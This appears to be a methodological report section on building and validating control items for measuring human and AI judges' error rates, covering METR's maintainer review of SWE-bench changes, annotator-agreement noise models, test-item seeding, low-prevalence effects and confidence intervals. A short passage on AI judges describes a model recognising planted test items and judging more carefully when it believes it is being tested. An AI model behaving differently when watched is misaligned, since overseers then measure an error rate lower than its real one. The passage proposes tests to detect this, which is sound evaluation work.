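METR's study used human code changes that had already been accepted into their projects. Relying on those acceptances as expert verdicts was cheaper than commissioning someone to certify the changes. But the changes show how difficult it is to interpret a control item when nobody has recorded why its verdict is right.

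The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix problems that users of open-source software have reported, and automated tests check whether they succeeded. Two of METR's four maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The 296 AI-written changes came from five models and covered 95 problems, and the 47 human changes were a randomly chosen half of the originals. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%.

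The AI models' scores were on average 35 percentage points lower than the automated tests had suggested. METR divided the scores by 68%, the acceptance rate for human changes, which reduced the gap by nearly a third, to 24 points.

If every human change deserved acceptance, the maintainers mistakenly rejected about 15 of 47 changes, a false rejection rate of 32%, which is eight times the rate in the invented study. But about 85% of the human changes received a progress rating of 80% or more, and only about seven were rated lower. The maintainers must therefore have considered at least eight of the 15 rejected changes nearly ready. Someone who misunderstands a fix will probably give it a low rating as well as rejecting it, so a rejection with a high rating seems more likely to come from a maintainer who understood the fix and wanted something tidied up.

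There are other reasons to think differing standards are a plausible explanation. The code was old, and a project's expectations may change. Maintainers routinely ask for revisions before accepting a change, and doing so doesn't mean the change is bad. They also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, and they may have recognised some human changes from their own projects, both of which would tend to raise the acceptance rate.

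Most of the rejections probably reflect differing standards, but the data can't confirm this because only one maintainer reviewed each change. To find out, several maintainers would have to review the same human changes and give reasons. A rejection would be an error if one maintainer reported a bug and the others showed that the code worked, while a disagreement about whether a function needed a clearer name would be ambiguity.

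Dividing by 68% makes three assumptions about the maintainers. It assumes that all of their rejections of human changes were mistakes, that they wrongly reject good AI changes just as often, and that they never accept a bad change. The last assumption matters even if the other two are true. Suppose that 34% of an AI model's changes are accepted, and that the maintainers accept 68% of good changes but also let through 8% of bad ones. If *s* is the share of changes that are good, then

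0.68*s* + 0.08(1 − *s*) = 0.34

which gives *s* = 0.43, compared with the 0.50 that METR's method produces.

If the rejections came from stricter standards, 34% is already the share of AI changes that meet those standards. The adjusted 50% is still useful because it means the maintainers accepted the model's work half as often as they accepted human work, but it doesn't estimate how much of the model's work is good.

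The sample of human changes is also small. An acceptance rate of 68% among 47 changes corresponds to 32 acceptances, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) of about 54% to 80%. Dividing 34% by each end gives an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. It also affects the main result. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 23% of AI changes on average before the adjustment, so the gap of 24 points could be as small as 15 or as large as 29. Even at 15 points, the tests would have overstated the models' success. If the maintainers had reviewed all 95 human changes, the interval would have been about 30% narrower.

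### Why agreement is weak evidence

Many researchers treat a verdict as right if all their annotators agree on it. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) works out how much ambiguity can remain among the items that annotators agree on.

In their model, every item is either easy or hard. Annotators always agree on easy items, and each flips a coin on hard ones. Hard items correspond to ambiguous ones, because the annotators' instructions and theory don't determine the right label. The coin flips sometimes match, so annotators agree on some hard items by chance, which makes those items look easy.

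Suppose that two annotators choose between two labels for each of 1,000 items and agree on 900. According to the model, all 100 disagreements are on hard items, where each annotator's label is a fair coin flip. Two fair coins match as often as they differ, so there should be about another 100 hard items on which the annotators agreed by luck, or about 11% of the 900 agreed items.

The number could be higher, because the annotators may have been unusually lucky. Let *d* be the number of disagreements, *x* the number of hidden hard items, and *p* the probability that the annotators agree on a hard item. If any total number of hard items was equally likely beforehand, then

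P(*x* | *d*) ∝ C(*d* + *x*, *d*) · *p*<sup>*x*</sup>

Here C(*d* + *x*, *d*) counts the ways to choose which *d* of the *d* + *x* hard items produced a disagreement, and *p*<sup>*x*</sup> is the probability that the coins matched on all the others. With *d* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, *x* is at most 125 with 95% probability. So up to 125 of the 900 agreed items, or 13.9%, may be coin flips (the paper gives 13.8%).

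Most researchers would be satisfied with this level of agreement, because Cohen's kappa would be about 0.8 and the usual threshold for acceptable data is 0.67. But we could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the agreed items are easy only if the two annotators disagreed on no more than 33 of the 1,000. In the invented study, the judges disagreed on 88 outputs and agreed on 312. If they were guessing at random on all 88, they would also have agreed by chance on about 88 outputs where they were guessing. More than a quarter of the control items picked from the agreed outputs would then be ambiguous.

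Adding annotators helps because they are less likely to all agree by chance. With three annotators, *p* falls to 0.25. If 800 of 1,000 items are easy, the three will probably agree on about 850, and the upper limit on the share of agreed items that are coin flips falls to 7.7%. With five, *p* is 0.0625. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example in which five annotators agree on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is about 0.64, which many researchers would reject as too low, yet at most 5% of the agreed items are coin flips. Kappa over the whole set is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the unanimous items are.

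The coin flip is a simplification, but it has some basis in earlier work on metaphors by the same researchers, where some annotators changed their own labels when they looked again four to eight weeks later. However, the model doesn't allow for mistakes on easy items, and the paper says that it would need to if there were many annotators. Mistakes cause some of the disagreements, and treating these as ambiguity makes the model predict too many hidden hard items. Mistakes also mean that requiring unanimity removes many clear items. If five people each err independently on 6% of clear items, at least one of them will err on about 27% of those items, and the researchers will discard them.

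Shared preferences have the opposite effect. If both judges pass 80% of ambiguous outputs, they will agree on 68% of them, so 100 disagreements would imply about 212 hidden ambiguous items, not 100. The model can't detect this with two judges because it estimates each judge's coin from the items on which they disagreed, and on those items one always says "pass" when the other says "fail". Any shared preference cancels out, and the estimate of *p* can never be higher than 0.5. The 13.9% could therefore be far too low if the two judges trained together or share a habit of giving the benefit of the doubt.

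### When the judges being tested choose the items

Agreement is even weaker evidence when it comes from the judges whose errors the researchers want to measure. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 versions of an AI judge, combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges decided whether 600 answers to very difficult questions were correct, with the verified answer to compare against.

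The researchers labeled most of the answers using the judges' own verdicts, treating a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 judges gave it. The judges were unanimous on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The researchers labeled the remaining 47, which they called "ambiguous", by hand.

The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. But they could not be counted as wrong on the 429 unanimous answers, because the researchers defined the unanimous verdict as correct. On each of the next 124 answers, no more than six of the 60 judges could be counted as wrong. As a result, 1,004 of the 1,267 errors fell on 47 answers. Since every judge could see the verified answer, most of the unanimous verdicts are probably right. But if all 60 judges had made the same mistake, they would all have been counted as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that relying partly on consensus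 weakens their findings about accuracy.

Unanimity among these 60 judges is much weaker evidence than unanimity among 60 independent judges would be, because many of them were variants of the same model. On the 47 disputed answers, judges that differed only in reasoning effort gave different verdicts 13.5% of the time, and judges that differed only in the underlying model did so 36.5% of the time. Two independent flips of a fair coin would differ 50% of the time.

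The judges may also have had instructions that called for different verdicts. Under the longest prompt, judges had to fail a response if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final answer looked right. Judges with that prompt made 159 errors on the 124 near-unanimous answers, compared with 47 for judges with the shortest prompt. In most of the 159, the judge failed an answer that the majority had passed. Some of those judges may have followed their instructions and still been marked wrong, because most judges had less demanding instructions.

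If a researcher used the 429 unanimous answers as control items for these same judges, the baseline error rate would be zero. Every disagreement on other items would then count as ambiguity, even if carelessness had caused it. The 90% rule that Toledo and colleagues used to choose test questions has a milder form of the same problem. Agreement can still help researchers find candidate control items if the people who agree are not the judges in the study and somebody then checks the candidates by other means.

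### An acceptance test for a control item

A researcher can test each candidate item as follows before using it. The example is the survey analysis from the previous section, in which an analyst made a known-bad output by duplicating half of the responses.

1. Write down the verdict and the reason for it, naming the relevant part of the output and the instruction that it breaks. For example: "Fail. The report claims 1,500 respondents, but 500 of them appear twice in the data, so the result looks more certain than it is. The instructions say to fail any analysis with an error that serious."

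2. Check that the judges can discover the reason from the material they will receive. If they get the report without the data, they have no way to find the duplicates, and passing the report isn't a mistake.

3. Ask two experts to judge the item without knowing the official verdict. They should not have made the item, and they should not be judges in the study. If the item is a known-good output, they should also try to write the strongest case for failing it.

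4. Show the reason to any expert who gave the other verdict, and ask whether they overlooked something or would still defend their view. Keep the item if they overlooked something, since it is probably hard but clear. Drop it if they can still defend their verdict under the instructions. If an expert failed the report for some other reason, check whether the original analysis was good enough to pass.

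5. Fix the set of items before the judges start. If most of the judges later contradict an official verdict, ask the experts to check the written reason again without telling them how the judges voted. Drop the item only if the reason turns out to be wrong or open to dispute, and report the error rate both with and without it.

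## Mixing control items into the judging work

Even a sound set of control items gives a misleading error rate if judges treat them differently from the real items. Judges may see the control items only at the start of a session, when their attention is fresh, or they may recognise them and read them twice.

### How much of the work

Seeds make up about 5% of an examiner's marking in England. Test questions made up at least a fifth of each worker's judgements in the study by Toledo and colleagues, and 25% in *VIRATrustData* (Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues, 2022), in which paid workers judged whether messages to a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines expressed trust. In the invented study, 100 of each judge's 500 items (20%) are control items.

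The exam boards can use a small share of control items because they mark so much. Four boards gave Rhead and colleagues data for their 2016 report that included about 11.8 million marked seeds. Online workers can leave at any time, so researchers who want to assess each worker need more control items early on. Friedman and colleagues removed anyone who failed more than 30% of the test questions, which would be unfair to a worker who had answered only three.

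The number of control items matters more than their share of the work. If they made up 5% of the items, each judge in the hypothetical study would see about 21 control items with the 400 real ones, or roughly ten of each kind. One wrongly accepted item would then raise that judge's false acceptance rate by about ten percentage points.

Control items also take time away from the real ones. If each verdict takes 15 minutes, a judge in the invented study spends 25 of 125 hours on outputs whose right verdict the researchers already know. If only 5% of the items were controls, the judge could get through 475 real items in the same time.

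Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite a rule of thumb from research on tasks such as estimating a product's price. The number of control questions should be the square root of the number of answers each worker gives, or about 22 for 500 verdicts. That may be enough to decide how much weight to give each worker's answers, but it would be too few for the invented study, which needs to estimate separate error rates for good and bad outputs.

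### Positions in the session

Judges' accuracy can change as they work. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around the faces in photographs. Workers who had no control questions, or had them all at the beginning, became less accurate as they completed more photographs. Accuracy stayed steady among workers who had control questions throughout. An error rate measured at the start of a session can therefore be too low for the rest of it.

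In the invented study, the researchers could divide each judge's 500 items into ten blocks of 50, and put five known-good and five known-bad outputs at random positions in each block. Judges might notice the pattern if the researchers took the simpler approach of making every fifth item a control. The blocks also let the researchers check whether judges get worse as they work, because the two judges together give 100 control verdicts in each half of the work. Each judge should get the items in a different order, so that they aren't both tired when they reach the same outputs.

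Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried putting control questions at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, then in one of every 20 tasks after the fiftieth. Over 100 tasks, control questions make up about 11% of the work instead of 20%, and they identify poor workers early. This schedule is less suitable for estimating an error rate, because about three quarters of the checks come in the first 34 tasks.

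### Keeping control items hidden

A judge who recognises a control item will probably take more care with it, which makes the measured error rate too low. Suppose the judges in the invented study recognised 30% of the known-bad outputs and judged all of those correctly. They wrongly passed 8% of known-bad outputs overall, so they must have wrongly passed about 11.4% of the ones they didn't recognise. The higher figure is a better estimate of how often they wrongly pass real bad outputs.

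Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid control items among the X-rays that a hospital's breast-screening radiologists read every day. Over nine months they inserted 50 cases with confirmed cancer and 50 that had stayed clear for at least two years. They gave each case a fictitious name, request number and date of birth, but kept the real year of birth. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, yet none reported recognising an inserted case while reading it. This suggests that researchers can tell judges that some items are checks without revealing which ones.

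Control items have to look like the AI outputs they are mixed with. If the real items are AI-written summaries of court rulings, a known-good summary written by a lawyer may stand out because of its style. An AI-written summary that a lawyer has checked and corrected would be a better control item. It should have the same headings and layout as the others and cover the same kinds of case.

The length of control items matters even if judges don't recognise them as controls. The photographs in Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiment contained between one and 14 faces, and workers' accuracy fell as the number rose. If the control photographs had all contained two faces, they would have overestimated workers' accuracy on the crowded ones. Two-page control reports would probably overestimate judges' accuracy on 20-page reports in the same way.

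Judges can also recognize known-bad outputs as control items if they have seen the originals. If the researchers in the invented study made their 50 known-bad outputs by damaging the 50 known-good ones, each judge would read both versions of every control report. A judge who noticed would know that both were control items and could find the flaw by comparing them. The researchers could damage a different set of good outputs, but they would then have to check 100 outputs instead of 50. They could also give the original to one judge and the damaged copy to the other, but then they couldn't tell whether the two judges make the same mistakes.

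After the session, researchers can ask each judge to mark the items they think were control items. In the invented study, a judge who marks 30 items at random will pick about six control items. If a judge's 30 marked items include 20 control items, the judge can recognise them, and the researchers should treat the measured error rate as a lower limit.

### Feedback and visible gold

CrowdFlower's system showed workers the correct answer when they got a gold question wrong. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this kind of feedback *visible gold* and tested it in their experiment with photographs. They used 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from one to 14, and left out any with cartoons or statues that could make the right answer ambiguous. They scored each box by dividing the area where it overlapped the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered, and they scored a missed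 face as zero.

Workers without visible gold averaged 73.7 out of 100. The researchers tried paying more for photographs with more faces, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting the photographs into smaller tasks and having workers improve each other's boxes. None of these raised the score. Visible gold on one task in five raised it to 75.5. After submitting a control photograph, the worker saw the correct boxes next to their own and how many faces they had missed.

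An improved version reached 79.3, and most of the gain came from photographs with many faces. Workers could see their running accuracy at the top of the screen and earned bonuses for high accuracy. Anyone who failed a control photograph immediately got another one, and the researchers blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average.

The improved version combined feedback, bonuses and blocking, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed. Many workers in the visible gold groups also left after a few tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed this because they thought some were leaving to avoid the quality checks. But when careless workers leave, the average rises even if nobody improves.

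Visible gold also helps researchers find their own mistakes, because workers can object when a gold answer is wrong. Toledo and colleagues let workers contest test questions and switched off the unsuitable ones.

Feedback on control items can help judges produce better labels, but a study measuring how often judges make mistakes should avoid giving it during the session, because the error rate may fall as they learn. Feedback also teaches judges what control items look like. If the known-bad outputs all contain duplicated survey responses, judges will learn to look for duplicates and may catch them more often without getting better at noticing other flaws.

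Feedback can also reduce the ambiguity that researchers are trying to measure. Suppose the instructions say to fail any report with a "serious" error, and two judges understand the word differently. If the researchers explain to both judges why ten reports failed, the judges may adopt the researchers' reading and disagree less on real items. That is useful if the aim is to improve the instructions, but the remaining disagreement no longer shows how ambiguous the original instructions were.

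Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving feedback only in a practice round that has its own control items. Judges can raise objections and learn the task during practice. If the practice round settles what "serious" means, the study measures the ambiguity that remains after training, and the researchers should say so.

### Using a control item again

A judge who sees the same control item twice may remember their earlier verdict, so each judge should see each item once. If researchers have to reuse items, they should leave a long gap. Six of the radiologists in the breast-screening study read all 100 cases again nine months later, and Evans and colleagues excluded from their main comparison any case that a radiologist had read before. Including those cases made little difference to the results.

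Reusing control items with new judges is safer, but judges who share information can recognise previously used items. Long projects need enough control items to replace old ones regularly.

### How common bad outputs are

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people detected about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did.

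The second reading of the X-rays in the study by Evans and colleagues shows how much this could matter for control items. Six radiologists, who knew they were in a study, read the 100 cases in about three hours. Half of the cases showed cancer, the same mix as the control set in the invented study. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers. The hospital's radiologists had missed 30% when the same cases appeared in their daily work, where about 1% of patients had cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, all six radiologists found seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The false alarm rate was higher in the later session, 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

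The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a patient's health is at stake, which would make them miss fewer cancers in daily work. But people may also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, which could explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause of the gap, a separate test session would have made the radiologists look much better than they were in practice.

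Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying one was present, so they missed more real targets and typically raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. The average shift in the evidence people needed was large, but smaller studies found larger shifts, so the published average is probably too high. Feedback after every answer made the shift larger, which is another reason to avoid it while judges work.

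*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If its conclusion is right, many of the misses are lapses of attention, and the lapse rate depends on how often targets appear.

In most of these experiments, people looked for things in images. Looking for an error in a long report is similar, but deciding whether the error is serious is closer to categorizing. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items without feedback. When one category became rare, the participants began to include milder cases in it. If most reports are sound, judges may overlook more flaws, but they may also start failing reports for trivial ones, so researchers can't assume that error rates will move in the same direction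 as in visual search.

The effect of a half-bad control set depends on whether researchers mix it with the real items. Suppose 10% of the 400 real outputs in the invented study are bad. With the 100 control items mixed in, 90 of the 500 outputs are bad, or 18%. Judges then have the same expectations for control and real items, so the half-bad set causes no mismatch within the study. If judges did the control items in a separate block, they would see 50% bad outputs there and 10% in the rest of the work.

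The breast-screening figures give an idea of how large the resulting error could be. Suppose two judges each wrongly pass 12% of bad outputs in the control block, but 30% of bad outputs in the rest of the work. If their mistakes are independent, those mistakes will make them disagree on about 21% of bad outputs in the control block and 42% outside it. Researchers who applied the 21% figure to the rest of the work would wrongly attribute about half of this disagreement there to ambiguity.

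Mixing in control items doesn't show how people perform in ordinary work, where bad outputs may be much rarer. A human overseer who checks an AI agent's actions may see one bad action in a thousand, and will probably miss a larger share of them than a judge in a study where 18% are bad. Researchers could match the control set to the real share of bad outputs, but at 10% they would need 450 known-good outputs to go with 50 known-bad ones. It is more practical to make control items a small share of a large project. With 1,900 real outputs, the same 100 control items would raise the share of bad outputs only from 10% to 12%.

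Known-bad outputs can also change how people judge the real items. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the real trials. They then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a letter, usually the same one. Students became better at finding that letter in the real trials, with detection rising from 70.5% to 78.9%, averaged across students with and without feedback on the extra trials. Detection improved even among students who got no feedback and could not tell the extra trials from the real ones.

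Detection of the other letter, which was rare in the extra trials, barely changed. In a second version, where only one letter appeared in the extra trials, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the common letter, but did not examine more shapes overall.

If the known-bad reports contain duplicated data, judges of AI outputs might find more duplicates in the real reports but miss as many other errors as before. To limit this, researchers should insert flaws as varied as those they expect in real outputs. They can also have another group of judges assess some of the real outputs without any control items, and compare how many of those outputs each group fails.

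It is less clear whether such items also cause more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but their students rarely raised false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier experiment, inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. With a similar effect in pass/fail judging, judges would catch more bad outputs but also reject more good ones. Control items could also change verdicts on ambiguous outputs, because a judge who expects flaws may choose "fail" when both verdicts are defensible.

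### AI judges

All of these experiments tested people. An AI judge that receives each output in a separate request has no memory of the others, so it can't get tired, learn from earlier feedback or notice how many outputs were bad. These effects become possible if researchers put several outputs into one request.

An AI judge might still treat control items differently. It may have seen a published control item and its verdict during training, or it may recognise a crudely inserted flaw as a test. Researchers can check whether the model recognises the items by giving it equal numbers of control and real outputs, one at a time, and asking whether each is a planted test. If the model can't tell them apart, it will be right about half the time.

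A model that can identify control items when asked doesn't necessarily judge them differently. Researchers can test whether it does by having it judge the same outputs under two prompts. One prompt says the verdicts will be used to test the judge, and the other says they will decide whether a customer receives the work. If the model makes fewer mistakes under the first prompt, its error rate on recognisable control items is probably lower than its error rate on real work. This comparison is easier with an AI judge than with a person, because the model doesn't remember its first verdict.

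### Outputs that take an hour to judge

If each output in the invented study took an hour to judge, the 100 control items would take each judge 100 hours. Researchers could instead use shorter control segments, such as the part of a report that explains how the agent chose its sample. At 15 minutes each, 100 segments would take 25 hours.

Exam boards already divide long work in this way. In most on-screen marking in England, different examiners mark the separate answers in a student's script. Some boards insert single answers as seeds, while others insert whole scripts.

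A short extract used as a control item stands out among hour-long reports. Researchers can hide it by splitting the real reports into segments too, but then judges no longer decide whether a whole report is good enough, and they can't find flaws that depend on two distant parts. For example, a report's method section might say that the agent dropped incomplete responses, while its conclusion describes everyone who was surveyed.

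Splitting the work doesn't necessarily make judges more accurate either. In a study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers who boxed at most three marked faces at a time scored 71.7 or 67.5, depending on how the faces were marked, compared with 73.7 for whole photographs. Only 67.5 was significantly worse. The average task time was more than three times as long when the work was split.

The error rate for a segment also differs from the error rate for a whole report. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a serious flaw in 4% of sound segments, and fails a report if any of its six segments seems to have one. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will wrongly fail 1 − 0.96<sup>6</sup>, or about 22%, of sound reports. Rhead and colleagues made a similar assumption when they combined errors on separate answers into an estimate for a whole exam paper. Their reason was that different examiners usually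 mark different answers, and they noted that the assumption may not hold when one person marks them all. A single judge may be careless or careful throughout a report, so the 22% is only a rough guide.

A compromise is to use segments for most of the control work and add a few full-length control reports. With ten full-length reports per judge, researchers could detect only a large difference between the error rates on segments and on full reports. But if judges wrongly failed three of five sound reports when their error rate on segments implied about one, researchers would have good reason not to rely on the segments.

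## Computing the error rate from the control items

In the invented study, the judges have a false rejection rate of 4% (4 of 100 verdicts on known-good outputs) and a false acceptance rate of 8% (8 of 100 on known-bad ones). In total, 12 of the 200 verdicts were wrong, so the pooled error rate is 6%.

### Keeping the two rates apart

The pooled error rate is 6% only because half of the control items are bad. If 10% of the real outputs are bad, the judges' error rate on real outputs should be about 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 8% = 4.4%. Using 6% would overstate it by more than a third.

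The two mistakes also distort a study's results in opposite directions. False rejections lower the share of outputs that a judge passes, and false acceptances raise it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for AI judges that mark answers right or wrong. A judge with the rates in the invented study passes 96% of good outputs and 8% of bad ones. If 90% of the outputs are good, it passes 87.2%, which is too few. If 30% are good, it passes 34.4%, which is too many. The mistakes cancel out only when two thirds are good. Lee and colleagues work backwards from the pass rate to the true share of good outputs, much as the equation for METR's scores did above, and the calculation needs both error rates.

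Error rates for different kinds of item can be much further apart than 4% and 8%. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), 228 paid workers chose which dictionary meaning a word had in a sentence. For the verb "add", their average accuracy was 90% when the sentence used the most common meaning and 19% when it used one rare meaning. These figures are estimates, because the researchers inferred the right answers from all the workers' labels instead of using control items. A single accuracy figure for "add" would mostly reflect accuracy on the common meaning.

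### How uncertain the rates are

Another 100 control items would probably not have produced exactly 12 errors. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the simplest version for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent verdicts:

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 12 errors in 200 verdicts, the formula gives an interval of 2.7% to 9.3%. It works poorly when errors are rare. If a judge makes no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the judge's true error rate is known to be zero.

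Wilson's interval avoids this problem. It contains every true error rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For the pooled rate, this gives 3.5% to 10.2%. The interval extends further above 6% than below it because an error rate can't be negative. For the separate rates, which rest on 100 verdicts each, it gives 1.6% to 9.8% for false rejection and 4.1% to 15.0% for false acceptance. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and the difference between 4% and 8% could easily be due to chance. The researchers should still keep the rates separate, but they shouldn't claim that the judges are more lenient than strict.

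These intervals treat the 200 verdicts as independent, which they probably aren't. Both judges saw the same 100 control items, and an item that misleads one may well mislead the other. If the 12 errors came from both judges failing on the same six items, the second judge added no information. The study would then effectively have found six errors in 100 verdicts, with an interval of 2.8% to 12.5%. If the errors fell on 12 different items, 3.5% to 10.2% is about right. Real studies usually fall between these two cases.

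Miller shows how much this can matter. Some reading tests for AI models ask several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage gets several questions wrong. On one such test, allowing for this raised the standard error (the typical chance variation in a score) from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that asked the same questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Researchers can allow for the problem by resampling whole items with all their verdicts, instead of single verdicts. If the control set contains both a good report and a damaged copy of it, they should resample the pair together.

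### When nobody makes a mistake

A judge who gets all 50 known-good outputs right could still have a fairly high false rejection rate. A judge who wrongly rejects 6% of such outputs has a 0.94<sup>50</sup>, or 4.5%, chance of judging all 50 correctly. By the *rule of three*, after *n* independent verdicts without an error, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. That is 6% for 50 verdicts and 1% for 300.

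If two judges each err independently at the upper limit of 6% on clear outputs, they will disagree on about 11% of them, which is half of the 22% disagreement in the invented study. A perfect score on 50 control items therefore doesn't justify attributing all of the disagreement to ambiguity.

### One rate per judge or one for everybody

The judges may also have different error rates, which the pooled 6% would not show. If one judge made three of the 12 errors and the other made nine, their rates would be 3% and 9%, with Wilson intervals of 1.0% to 8.5% and 4.8% to 16.2%. Two equally reliable judges would split 12 errors at least this unevenly about one time in seven, so the split would be weak evidence that the second judge is worse. It would also hardly affect the expected rate of disagreement. Independent mistakes should make the judges disagree on 11.5% of clear items if their rates are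 3% and 9%, and on 11.3% if both rates are 6%. Individual rates matter more for deciding whom to retrain or whose verdicts to trust.

When there are many judges, researchers can give them all the group's error rate, but this ignores real differences between judges. They can also calculate each judge's rate from that judge's verdicts alone, but this treats differences due to luck as differences in skill. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each judge's rate towards the group's, and moves it further when the judge has given few verdicts.

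Suppose 20 judges have an average error rate of 6%, and the researchers give this average the same weight as 100 verdicts. For a judge with *x* errors in *n* verdicts, the estimate is

(*x* + 0.06 × 100) / (*n* + 100)

A judge with no errors in 50 verdicts gets an estimate of 4% instead of 0%, and one with six errors in 50 gets 8% instead of 12%. But a judge with 60 errors in 500 gets 11%, because 500 verdicts outweigh the group average. In a real analysis, a statistical model estimates the weight of the group average, 100 here, from how much the judges differ beyond what chance would produce. Larger differences give a lower weight. A weight of 100 means that judges' true error rates typically differ from the average by about 2.4 percentage points.

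A baseball case study from Stan, a project that makes software for fitting statistical models, shows why extreme early results deserve suspicion. It uses the records of 18 hitters from the 1970 season. The six with the most hits in their first 45 attempts succeeded 34.8% of the time in those attempts and 28.3% over the rest of the season. The eight with the fewest early hits went from 20.6% to 28.9%, slightly overtaking the early leaders. Control items give a similar kind of data, with even fewer attempts per person in many studies.

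Partial pooling also improves estimates for people who label data. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) found in simulations that models with partial pooling estimated more accurately how reliably annotators recognise species, especially when each annotator had labelled little. Braylan and colleagues warn that without such pooling, confident but wrong estimates of reliability can make a weighted vote little better than picking one worker at random. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), models of annotators who disagree have generally moved from separate estimates to partial pooling.

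The invented study has only two judges, which is too few to estimate how much judges in general differ. Its researchers should report each judge's error rate, with intervals, next to the pooled rate.

An AI judge's error rates can also depend on whose work it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, using an index that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the better model look clearly worse. A study that compares two AI agents therefore needs control items made from both agents' work, and separate error rates for each agent.

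### Removing judges and measuring the rest

As the earlier gold-question example showed, judges who pass a screening look more accurate on the screening items than they are. The judges in that example were equally reliable, but the bias remains when judges differ, because some bad ones get lucky and stay. Suppose 80 judges err on 5% of clear items and 20 err on 25%, for an average of 9%. The researchers again remove everyone who gets two or more of ten control items wrong, and lose about 15 of the poor judges and seven of the good ones. The 78 who remain have a true average error rate of 6.3%, so the screening helped. But they got only 3.7% of the control items wrong, and the researchers would report that figure.

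The researchers can fix this by randomly splitting the control items into two sets, one for removing judges and one for estimating the error rate of those who stay. If they gave the 78 remaining judges ten new control items each, they would find a rate of about 6.3%, subject to random variation. They can use the practice items to remove judges and the items mixed into the main work to estimate the error rate. If they also remove judges during the main work, they need to reserve some items for the estimate alone.

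The same thing happens when researchers choose an AI judge. Suppose they try 60 prompts on the same 200 control items, and every prompt has a true error rate of 6%. If the mistakes are independent, the best prompt will typically make only about five errors, an apparent error rate of 2.5%. The researchers should test the winning prompt on new control items before reporting its accuracy.

### Errors that change and errors that repeat

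Researchers can easily have an AI judge assess the same control item several times. Some errors will change from run to run, while others will recur every time. The two kinds can produce the same error rate but have different remedies.

Two AI judges could each assess 100 control items five times and get 6% of their verdicts wrong. The first might get the same six items wrong in every run, while the second has a 6% chance of error on any verdict, whatever the item. A majority vote over the five runs would leave the first judge's error rate at 6% but lower the second's to about 0.2%.

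*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems' medical reasoning, uses three measures that together can distinguish these judges: average accuracy, the share of items a system gets right in every run, and the share on which it gives the same verdict in every run. Both imaginary judges have an average accuracy of 94%. The first is right in every run on 94% of items and consistent on all items. The second is right in every run on about 73% of items and consistent on about the same share.

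How much real AI judges vary depends on the model and the task. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, set to zero. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older models with a temperature of 1 changed about 14% of their verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge assessed 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them.

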